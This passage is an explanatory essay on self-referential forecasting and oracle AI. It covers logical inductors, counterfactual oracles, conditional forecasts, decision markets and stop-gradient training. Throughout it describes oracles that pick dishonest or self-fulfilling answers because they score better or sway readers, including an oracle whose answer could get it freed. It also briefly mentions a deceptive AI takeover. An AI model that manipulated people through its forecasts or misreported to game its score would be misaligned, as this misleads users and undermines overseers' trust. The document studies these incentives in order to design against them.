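So P(G) is 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) is between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But it gives a 30% chance that P(G) is below 0.3, because that claim is G, and a 70% chance that P(G) is 0.3 or more. It can't be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that G is false.

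This combination requires a number below 0.3 that lies inside every interval around 0.3. No ordinary number does, so the system can allow for one only by counting worlds that contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that a system of this kind must give all its probability to worlds with non-standard arithmetic, which have whole numbers beyond the ordinary ones. Another post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that even if the system satisfies a reflection principle for every sentence, it must give probability zero to the general claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy that principle.

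The proof that such a P exists, like the proof for reflective oracles, uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem and gives no way to calculate P. A logical inductor is computable, but its prices only approach the right values over time. The real value of P(G) is exactly 0.3, so G is false as a claim about the real P, and the 30% chance doesn't correspond to any frequency. But the logical inductor's liar sentences each refer to the price on a different day, and 80 cents is close to the share of them that are true over many suitably spaced days.

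Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) treats such sentences differently, by adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth. In her account, some sentences have no single probability. The theory might establish only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

### Who has to trade continuously

The strongest reason to doubt that logical inductors solve the problem is that their designers chose which traders to admit. An outsider who could buy one share of the liar sentence whenever its price is below 80 cents, and sell one otherwise, would make a profit every day. If the sentence is true on 80% of days, he would gain 20 cents on those days and 80 cents on the others, an average of 32 cents a day. His program needs only a single comparison, so it is efficient in any ordinary sense. The guarantee that no efficient trader can profit therefore depends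 on excluding him because he trades discontinuously, not because of his computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a market can price statements about itself accurately only with something like continuity, since no balancing price exists once traders may change their orders abruptly at the threshold. This explains why they need the restriction. A designer can impose it on simulated traders, which are parts of the algorithm, but not on people who read the published prices. Participants in real markets with price triggers are free to change their orders abruptly.

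The 2016 paper also suggests but does not develop some ways to relax the restriction. Traders could submit rules that allow a range of orders at a single price, such as anything from buying one share to selling one at exactly 50 cents. Kakutani's theorem suits such rules better than Brouwer's. Or the market could hide its prices and give traders only random samples, so that a sentence priced at 80 cents would appear true in 80% of them. Traders would then be in much the same position as programs that consult a reflective oracle.

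### Guarantees without a date

The theorems about liar sentences and self-knowledge describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Someone using a logical inductor on day 1,000 can't tell from them whether the price of that day's liar sentence is close to 80 cents yet. If someone changed the prices on the first million days to arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor.

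No improved algorithm can fully remove this difficulty for prices in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any ε, a day after which the sentence must cost more than 1 − ε if it is provable. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price of 1 − ε or less after the day calculated for some ε. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1. But no program can decide whether every sentence is provable, for much the same reason that none can solve Turing's halting problem.

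The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any realistic set of sentences. If the day's orders involve 30 logically unrelated sentences, it must check more than a billion combinations of true and false for every list of prices it tries. Even with prices limited to whole cents, it would have about 10⁶⁰ lists to try, and later days require much finer prices. It also cannot focus on the questions someone wants answered.

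Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute but which resembles useful methods that combine the advice of many simple predictors. For a practical version, they suggest choosing a limited subject, admitting only a small collection of fast traders and finding roughly balanced prices with standard approximation methods. In 2016 they left it as an open empirical question whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns. Its designer could write every trader's rule as a ramp, which would be an advantage over a published forecast that people bet on.

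## Changing the question: hidden answers and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who can't publish a correct number about the contrarian may still be able to answer a different question. She can estimate how likely the event would be if nobody read her forecast, or how likely it would be if people took a particular action. These questions often have correct answers when the original one has none. It is harder to give a forecaster or an AI system a reason to answer them honestly, because people usually read the forecast, and they take only one of the possible actions. Several proposed solutions use chance to decide whether anyone reads the answer or which action people take.

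### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle AI that gains nothing by influencing its readers. They assumed the worst about the system: that it is extremely intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to set it free, and that it would then get the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

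1. Users ask about something a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes down its answer.
3. A random event called an erasure happens with a small probability, say 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months and then rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

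The reward is I × S, where S is the score, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing by persuading readers, because it gets no reward for an answer that anyone reads. It does best by predicting the share price that would follow an erasure, which its answer can't affect if nobody sees it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one with readers and one without. The answer influences the first copy, but the reward depends only on the second. The automatic system still receives the answer, so the design is safe only if the oracle can't manipulate that system.

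Suppose the two-line contrarian program prints 0 when it receives no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would predict 0, which is correct whenever the prediction is erased before the program sees it. But whenever the program receives this prediction, it prints 1.

### What hiding the answers costs

If 1% of answers stay hidden, users have to ask roughly 100 questions for each scored answer, or roughly 100,000 to give the oracle 1,000 training examples. Hiding half the answers would reduce this to two questions per scored answer, but users would lose half of what they asked for.

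After an erasure, the users also can't ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its forecast would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

The hidden cases must also be informative about the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment even after the answer is erased. If they would abandon the treatment without the oracle's advice, the automatic system would have no result to score.

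*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the machine uses to choose its answer. Users can then read every answer, but if they never hide one, they cannot directly check whether the machine's model of a world without readers is accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their own design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A public forecast was partly self-fulfilling, changing the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which its forecast was hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its public forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it learned to predict 6, but publishing that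 number raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, because publishing it would have produced a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

### An answer about a world without readers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it "describes the wrong world", because anyone who reads it knows that assumption is false. Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of probabilities that remains correct after people read it.

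How much this matters depends on how strongly readers react. A rain forecast loses no accuracy, since readers can't change the weather. For the bank in danger of a run, using the hidden answer can be an advantage. If depositors would stay calm without a forecast, the bank's chance of failure is 0.05, so the oracle answers 0.05. Publishing that number keeps them calm, and it remains correct. The ordinary Brier score didn't favour 0.05 over 0.95, but the counterfactual oracle's scoring does. However, if depositors were already so nervous that the bank had a 0.6 chance of failing without a forecast, publishing 0.6 would raise the chance to 0.65.

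Some users want an answer that defeats itself. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them. If an oracle predicts that a dam will burst in March and engineers repair the dam in response, the prediction was useful even though it didn't come true. A pollster, by contrast, usually wants to publish a number that will match the election result.

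### When other predictors guess the hidden answer

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider language models that predict what people would observe under conditions supplied by the user. A user might ask for a prediction conditional on everyone ignoring the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition might lead the model to predict a world where something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over.

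They suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a particular number. The user then asks the model for a prediction conditional on that number having come up. The prediction no longer has to assume a strange reason for people ignoring the output.

This works badly if the number is very unlikely. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 in 10 million chance that someone has rigged the generator to produce it. If a fair generator produces the number once in 100 draws, seeing it raises the probability of rigging to only about 1 in 100,000. If a fair generator produces it once in a million draws, the probability rises to about 9%. Users who make erasures rarer to avoid losing answers therefore give the model more reason to suspect tampering. Hubinger and colleagues add that people in the predicted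 world might take such an unlikely number as evidence that they are in a simulation, and act differently.

They consider other predictors a more serious problem. Suppose an erasure hides one firm's forecast of a bank failure, but a rival firm's AI works out what the forecast would have been and publishes it. Depositors react to the published copy, so the bank's survival depends on what the first system would have answered. If that system takes this into account, it can again choose an answer for its effects. The diagonal program D creates the same problem, because it calculates the prediction without being shown it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the outcome after an erasure doesn't depend on the answer, which is false in both cases.

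Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a model ignore every loop of this kind. They think users will probably have to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. That would strengthen Heitzig's objection, because readers who live among such systems would get a forecast for a world without them.

Another option is to ask only about the past, which a prediction can't change. But the model has information about at least one later event, its own construction. It might treat this as fixed and predict its own existence whatever conditions the user sets.

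They would ideally like a predictor whose predictions never depend on the effects of making them, a property they call consequence-blindness. They doubt that ordinary training would reliably produce such a predictor, partly because a prediction can influence its own outcome in many ways.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar result through training rather than by hiding answers. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers never influence its training. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, it can still predict the effects of publishing an answer. Separate code uses those predictions to withhold answers that seem too likely to cause harm. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof covers goals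 that arise inside the predictor, but not ordinary prediction errors or deliberate misuse.

### Forecasts that depend on an action

Users can ask what will happen if they take a particular action, instead of asking about a world without readers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 0.5, and that there will be few infections with distancing and many without it. The government then acts like the contrarian, so no single forecast can be right.

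The forecaster can instead predict few infections if the government imposes distancing and many if it doesn't. Suppose the government compares the two forecasts and chooses the action with fewer predicted infections. It imposes distancing, few infections follow, and the forecast is correct. The forecast would also have been correct if the government had chosen the action with more infections. The forecaster only has to know what each action leads to, and doesn't need to predict which one the government will choose.

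This works if the forecast affects the outcome only by affecting which action people choose. Suppose a forecaster predicts many infections if the government does not require distancing, and this frightens people into staying at home. There may then be few infections even without the requirement, and the forecast would be wrong. The forecaster could instead predict many infections if there is no requirement and people go out as usual. But each added condition multiplies the number of forecasts needed, so two policies and five levels of caution require ten.

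Boeken and colleagues prove that this requirement is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose we know which things can influence which, but not how. Then we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if every causal route from the forecast to the outcome passes through the conditions. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. That assumption would fail if officials imposed distancing only when secret data showed a severe outbreak. Many infections might then follow distancing even though it works.

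### Why ordinary scores reward misleading forecasts

Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and a doctor always chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. The forecaster knows both numbers. If she reports them honestly, the doctor chooses A, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, and her expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The lie is never discovered because nobody tries A. She gets a better score because B's results are easier to predict, but half as many patients recover.

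Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm introduced an example with these probabilities. In 2010 they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can fully prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which ones are good.

In this example, the forecast for the treatment that patients receive is at least correct. Boeken and colleagues show that scoring can reward a false forecast even for the action people take. Suppose a film studio will make an experimental film if the forecaster gives it at least a 10% chance of success, and will otherwise make a sequel, which has a 50% chance. The experimental film's true chance is 5%. If the forecaster is honest, the studio makes the sequel and her expected penalty is 0.25. If she reports 10% for the experimental film, the studio makes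 it and her expected penalty is 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05.

Their impossibility theorem shows that, for essentially every useful scoring rule of the ordinary kind, some way of choosing actions makes a false forecast score better than the correct one. This holds even if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, so that a correct conditional forecast exists.

The doctor could instead reward the forecaster for each cured patient, which would give them both the same goal. But this works only if the decision maker can put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for a government than for a doctor. This reward also leaves the forecaster free to exaggerate, as long as the best action still looks best. Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a proper score for the chosen action's forecast that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending.

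They also suggest removing the advantage of easy predictions. Even an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q) for a true chance q, and the forecasters above gain by lowering it. If the decision maker has several outcomes from the same forecast and action, she can estimate this unavoidable penalty and subtract it. The film forecaster would then face an expected penalty of 0.0025 for exaggerating and zero for honesty. The medical forecaster would get zero either way, so she would neither gain nor lose by lying about A. The method also needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken, and a government facing a new epidemic may have only one.

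### Decision markets and random choices

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets for such decisions. A decision market has a separate market for each possible action and, after the decision, cancels all bets on the actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes how this can go wrong when a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time.

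The markets currently give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. The market pays her for improving its forecasts, so she can earn money only by correcting A's forecast. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, but if she pushes B's forecast down to 65%, the manager hires A. Under the Brier score, she then expects to earn (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 points for correcting A's forecast, and she loses nothing for lying about B.

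Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose at random, with known probabilities that may strongly favour the better candidate. They then divide the expert's score for the chosen developer by the probability of that choice. Rare choices therefore count for more, and the expert's expected earnings on A's forecast don't depend on how likely the manager is to hire A:

| Chance of hiring A | Weight on A's score | Expected points if the manager hires A | Expected points overall |
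|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The same applies to her forecast for B. Lowering it from 80% to 65% now loses her 0.15² = 0.0225 points on average, whatever effect it has on the manager, so she no longer gains by lying. The weights are essential, because Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers decision makers who take every action with some probability but use unweighted scores.

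Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give experts a strict incentive for honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the manager never hires A, two experts who disagree only about A expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can give each of them a strict incentive to report her own opinion.

Making an unwanted choice rarer increases the largest possible payment. Suppose the manager might owe up to $1,000 before weighting and has a budget of $50,000. Each developer needs at least a 2% chance of being hired, because a smaller chance would mean a weight above 50 and a possible payment over budget. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the manager's maximum loss grows without limit.

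The manager also has to hire the worse developer when the draw requires it. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody would believe a promise to do so, and that decision markets probably need a more credible design before people can use them. A government facing an epidemic would similarly have to promise to let the disease spread with 1% probability.

Other researchers have tried to avoid random decisions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a proxy for the outcome, and the decision maker then takes the action that looks best. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) asks everyone to report at the same time, without seeing the other reports, so each person is unsure which action the combined reports will favour. Under suitable conditions, this uncertainty can replace the random draw, because each person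 still sees some chance of every action being chosen.

### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition between forecasters can also make a random choice unnecessary. Two forecasters advise the same decision maker, and each receives her own score minus the other's. Neither gains by steering the decision maker toward an easy-to-predict action, because that improves both scores equally.

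Suppose two forecasters advise the doctor choosing between treatment A, which cures half of patients, and treatment B, which cures a quarter. For each treatment, the doctor believes the more favourable forecast. If both forecasters claim that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B and neither forecaster outscores the other. But if either switches to the honest 50%, the doctor chooses A, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.3² = 0.09 points at the other's expense. If one forecaster instead exaggerates and claims that B cures 90%, the doctor chooses B, and a rival who reports 25% wins by an average of 0.65² = 0.4225 points.

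Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, every equilibrium leads to the best action and honest forecasts for that action. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules, where one forecaster's gain is always the others' loss, can achieve this. So developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The forecasters still have no strict reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. A decision maker who wants accurate forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among them, but she need only include those she would be willing to take. For example, a government could choose randomly between moderate and strict distancing without risking an uncontrolled epidemic.

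Forecasters may also have influence that the listed actions don't capture. Hudson describes a professor who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what he would order. A forecaster could predict that he won't enjoy his meal at one of them, which might lead him to order something cheap there. He can reduce this influence by listing every dish. If he repeatedly divides the options in half and asks which half is better, he needs only about ten comparisons for 1,000 dishes. Hudson proves that the forecasters remain honest throughout this search.

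Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them for influencing the decision. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen actions, but after an initial improvement they became less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When networks competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the results kept improving. Competition also largely stopped networks from influencing the decision when they had already learned to do so. It worked faster than training that only removed the reward for influence, as long as the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network.

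The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows more about treatment B than her rival can expect to win whenever the doctor chooses B, so she may have a reason to make A look worse, as the hiring expert did with developer B. The slightly different versions in Hudson's simulation disagreed about the probabilities without becoming dishonest, but Hudson leaves a proof for forecasters with different information to future work.

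## Which answer a trained oracle gives

An oracle AI that people consult openly has to answer the original question, with no erasures and no list of actions to choose from. If it has been trained with a proper scoring rule, can foresee its own influence and gives whichever answer will score best, its answer usually isn't self-consistent, even where a self-consistent answer exists.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability p that a region's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who see a high number fill up early, so the chance of a shortage rises with p. If that chance is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent answer is 0.4. The expected Brier penalty is the sum of (p − f(p))², which measures inaccuracy, and f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures the uncertainty that would remain even after a correct forecast.

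| Answer | Chance of a shortage | Inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total penalty is always 0.2 + 0.1p, so the oracle minimizes it by announcing 0, although it can predict that stations will then run dry on 20% of weekends. The false answer adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 by making the weekend easier to predict.

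In this region the false answer also makes shortages rarer. In a more nervous region, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-consistent answer is 0.6 and the best-scoring answer is 1. The oracle would announce that a shortage is certain and raise the chance of one from 60% to 80%. Its expected penalty is 0.20 in both regions, so we can't tell from the score whether its influence does good or harm.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when people react against a forecast. For the concert traffic with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, but 0.575 scores slightly better. With the lower forecast, a few more people drive, which raises the chance of a jam to 0.6125 and makes the outcome a little more predictable.

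Against the contrarian, the best-scoring answer is 0.5. This answer receives a penalty of 0.25, and the event does not happen. An oracle that has an accurate model of the contrarian predicts this when it answers.

The oracle can do better at other thresholds. If the contrarian's threshold is 0.3, announcing 0.3 prevents the event and gives a penalty of only 0.09. If the threshold is 0.8, there is no best answer, because announcing any number below 0.8 makes the event happen, and the penalty keeps falling towards 0.04 as the number gets closer to 0.8.

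### How far the best-scoring answer strays

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) model an expert, either a person or an AI system, who reports probabilities for a finite list of outcomes. The expert knows the reaction function f, but the person who chooses the scoring rule doesn't. They call a report honest if it is a fixed point of f, because it then matches what the expert believes will happen after the report.

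They prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest report can score worse than a dishonest one, even if there is exactly one fixed point and people react only weakly. The proof begins with a world where every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p. Every report is honest there, but some score better than others. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0 has none. Changing f slightly to f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p leaves 0.4 as the only fixed point, and so the only honest report. Its expected penalty is still 0.24, while the penalty for reporting 0 is only 0.04.

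A scoring rule that gave every honest forecast the same expected score would remove this temptation. But a proper rule can do that only by giving every forecast the same score whatever the outcome, and then the expert has no reason to be honest, even about events the forecast can't affect, such as the weather.

For the Brier score and a smooth f, the best report p satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5)

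if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. Such a report can be honest only if the slope there is zero or the report is exactly 0.5. The bank whose depositors react only to forecasts between 0.2 and 0.8 has a slope of zero at 0.05 and at 0.95, which is why both of those honest answers are also best-scoring ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that coincidences of this kind have probability zero if f is drawn at random from a suitable family of smooth functions. Their assumptions also give probability zero to reactions that are exactly flat, so the result doesn't show that dishonesty is almost universal. Rain, for example, doesn't react to forecasts, so an oracle can do no better than report the chance of rain honestly.

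They also limit the size of the error. Under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true chance by at most half the greatest slope of f. The following examples all have a self-consistent answer of 0.4:

| Slope of f | Best-scoring answer | Chance of the event after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.388 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.120 |
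| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The error shrinks again for steep slopes because the event's probability then nearly matches whatever the oracle announces. The last answer is almost accurate, but only because announcing it cut the chance of the event from 40% to 4%.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, roughly halves the largest possible error. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was 0. The petrol oracle therefore announces about 0.18 instead of 0, and the chance of a shortage is then 0.29.

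One of the paper's own examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09. But announcing 1 makes the chance of a run 0.946 and has an expected penalty of only 0.054, the lowest of any answer. A score-maximising AI would therefore announce 1, which would help cause the run and exaggerate its chance.

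To see how large errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, averaged 0.10 and was about 0.14 or more in a quarter of cases. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even split between the outcomes, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly the outcomes reacted.

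These figures are weak evidence about real oracles. In the random functions, a change in the report could typically shift the true probabilities by more than half the size of that change, and few published forecasts have that much influence.

### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the greatest possible slope L can keep the error below any chosen ε. One rule that achieves this uses K = L/ε and pays

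- e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens
- e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it doesn't.

For the petrol oracle, L is 0.5, so an error limit of 0.01 requires K = 50. The oracle then announces 0.42, and the chance of a shortage is 0.41.

The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. With K = 50, the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained this way might predict much worse near one half, and that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee.

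With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the oracle's error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. The possible forecasts then form a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and this shape contains curves along which all honest forecasts earn the same score. An oracle can shift its report along such a curve while losing little score. If people's reaction to the shift makes the outcome more predictable, the oracle gains by misreporting. With two outcomes there are no such curves, because the possible forecasts lie on a line.

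### Training that holds the outcome fixed

So far, the oracle has chosen the answer that will score best, taking into account the answer's own effect on the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent instead calculates, after each event, how the penalty would have changed if the answer had been slightly higher or lower, and adjusts the model accordingly. This calculation treats the outcome as fixed, even if the answer helped to cause it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient on the outcome.

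If the petrol oracle starts by announcing 0, there are shortages on 20% of weekends, so training pulls its answer up towards 0.2. Announcing 0.2 raises the chance of a shortage to 0.3, so training pushes the answer up again. If developers fully retrain the model each time, its answers are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Its average penalty rises from 0.20 towards 0.24, although each round of training is meant to reduce it.

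The average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, so training can settle only at a self-consistent answer. Whether it reaches one depends on the slope of f and the size of the adjustments, as it did for the museum that kept correcting its forecast.

People may also react by changing the model's inputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model that predicts how well a child will do at school from the number of books in the home. Parents who find this out may buy books, so the next version is trained on homes where the number of books relates differently to school performance.

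Reinforcement learning can lead to the best-scoring answer instead. In its basic form, it has the model try various answers and makes those that earned higher rewards more likely. Suppose the petrol oracle tries 0.3 on some weekends and 0.5 on others. The chance of a shortage is 0.35 after the first answer and 0.45 after the second, and the average penalty is 0.23 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Reinforcement learning therefore favours 0.3, and with further exploration it moves towards 0. Gradient descent that treats the outcome as fixed would raise the 0.3 and lower the 0.5, bringing both closer to 0.4.

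A stop-gradient doesn't help if another process selects models by their scores. Suppose a developer trains two petrol oracles. One settles at 0.4, and the other always announces 0 because of a bug. The developer keeps the second because its average penalty is lower. Hudson adds that competition between companies could have the same effect, and that a model might itself learn to search for the answer with the best expected score.

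Prediction markets reduce the problem by dividing influence over the outcome among traders. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose forecast is a weighted average of its traders' reports, with each trader scored separately. If each of 100 traders has a weight of 1% and they don't coordinate, none can change the chance of a shortage much, so accuracy matters far more to their scores than influence. The petrol market would then forecast about 0.399, whereas a single score-maximising oracle would announce 0.

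### The contrarian during training

The contrarian has no self-consistent answer, so training with a fixed outcome never converges. If developers completely retrain the model each time, its answers soon alternate between 0 and 1 forever, like those of the forecaster who repeated the previous day's weather.

Smaller adjustments reduce the swings. Suppose each adjustment moves the answer a tenth of the way towards the outcome. Starting from 0.3, the answers rise to 0.37, 0.433, 0.490 and 0.541, then fall to 0.487. Eventually they alternate between about 0.474 and 0.526, and the event happens every second time.

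This record resembles the calibrated but uninformative forecasts that a defensive forecaster makes on purpose. The average penalty is 0.277, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always announcing 0.5. Always announcing 0.5 would also affect the world differently, because the contrarian's event would never happen. If the developers freeze the model, it will keep giving one of its last two answers, and the event will happen either every time or never.

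Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for continuous reactions. They compare an oracle with a rival who sees each answer, knows how people will react to it, and then makes a private forecast. Under certain conditions, the oracle's average disadvantage shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does. Against the contrarian, the rival is always right, and no public oracle can be nearly as accurate.

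### Which self-consistent answer?

An oracle that maximises its score also prefers some self-consistent answers to others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it never prefers one that lies between two others. With the Brier score, it prefers the one furthest from 0.5. If the bank's self-consistent failure probabilities were 0.05 and 0.97 instead of 0.05 and 0.95, the expected penalties would be 0.0475 and 0.0291. The oracle would therefore answer 0.97, which would make the bank very likely to fail.

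Training with a fixed outcome does not favour answers in this way. For the original bank, an oracle that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.05 and one that starts above 0.5 ends at 0.95. The starting point may depend on the random numbers that initialised the model.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents these possibilities through an argument about a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. An intern worries that several predictions may be self-fulfilling, so the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, so its predictions may become self-fulfilling, but they may also cycle or wander.

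The mathematician's account applies to training with a fixed outcome. The bank forecast settles, while the forecasts for the strongly reacting museum and the contrarian can cycle without settling. The intern's worry applies more to a machine that compares complete futures before it answers.

An economist in the story raises a different danger by comparing the machine to a prediction market. A trader who can cause a surprising event makes money by betting on it first, so rewarding better predictions may also reward people for creating surprises. Oesterheld and colleagues' result about small traders doesn't rule this out, because it covers only influence through the forecast itself, and a trader with a tiny weight in the petrol market could still block a delivery road.

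### Drifting towards self-fulfilling answers

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include itself as just another machine, without representing that the prediction it is computing is that machine's next output. Nothing would then lead it to search for a prediction that makes itself true.

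One objection in the discussion that followed was that training tends to favour simple models. A model that predicts its own behaviour needs a description of how it makes predictions, and it already contains the machinery that makes them. Reusing that machinery is simpler than storing the same information twice, so a trained model might come to treat the machine it is predicting as itself.

A predictor can also gradually reach a self-consistent answer without any model of itself. Suppose the petrol oracle receives new data after each announcement, including its last answer and how drivers are responding. If users keep asking the same question, it may answer 0, then 0.2, then 0.3, until the answers stop changing near 0.4. Two oracles without self-models can also reach such an answer together if each predicts how drivers will react to the other's last answer.

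John_Maxwell later described another route, in which an oracle believes that some other machine is always right. Suppose the oracle predicts by drafting a story of the future and revising whatever seems implausible. If the trusted machine makes a forecast in the story that turns out to be wrong, the oracle revises the forecast. Drivers in the story then react to the new forecast, so the oracle revises the outcome too. The revisions stop only when the forecast and the outcome agree.

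All these routes amount to applying f repeatedly, so they succeed and fail in the same cases as retraining. They lead the petrol oracle to 0.4, but the answers keep reversing in the contrarian case.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss a model trained only on historical data. The model can't influence past events, so training gives it no practice in choosing answers for their effects. They say its reasoning could be a game between two parts when people later consult it about events it can influence. One part adjusts the answer to match the model's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the answer. Only a self-consistent answer leaves both parts with nothing to change.

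But if the first part predicts how the second will respond, it can give the best-scoring answer instead. Which of these a model learns depends on how it generalises beyond its training data, and its historical record can't show which one it has learned. Scoring only hidden answers removes the reward for influence during training, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will reason afterwards either.

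### Forecasters trained so far

The better AI forecasts become, the more reason people have to act on them, which makes their influence a practical matter.

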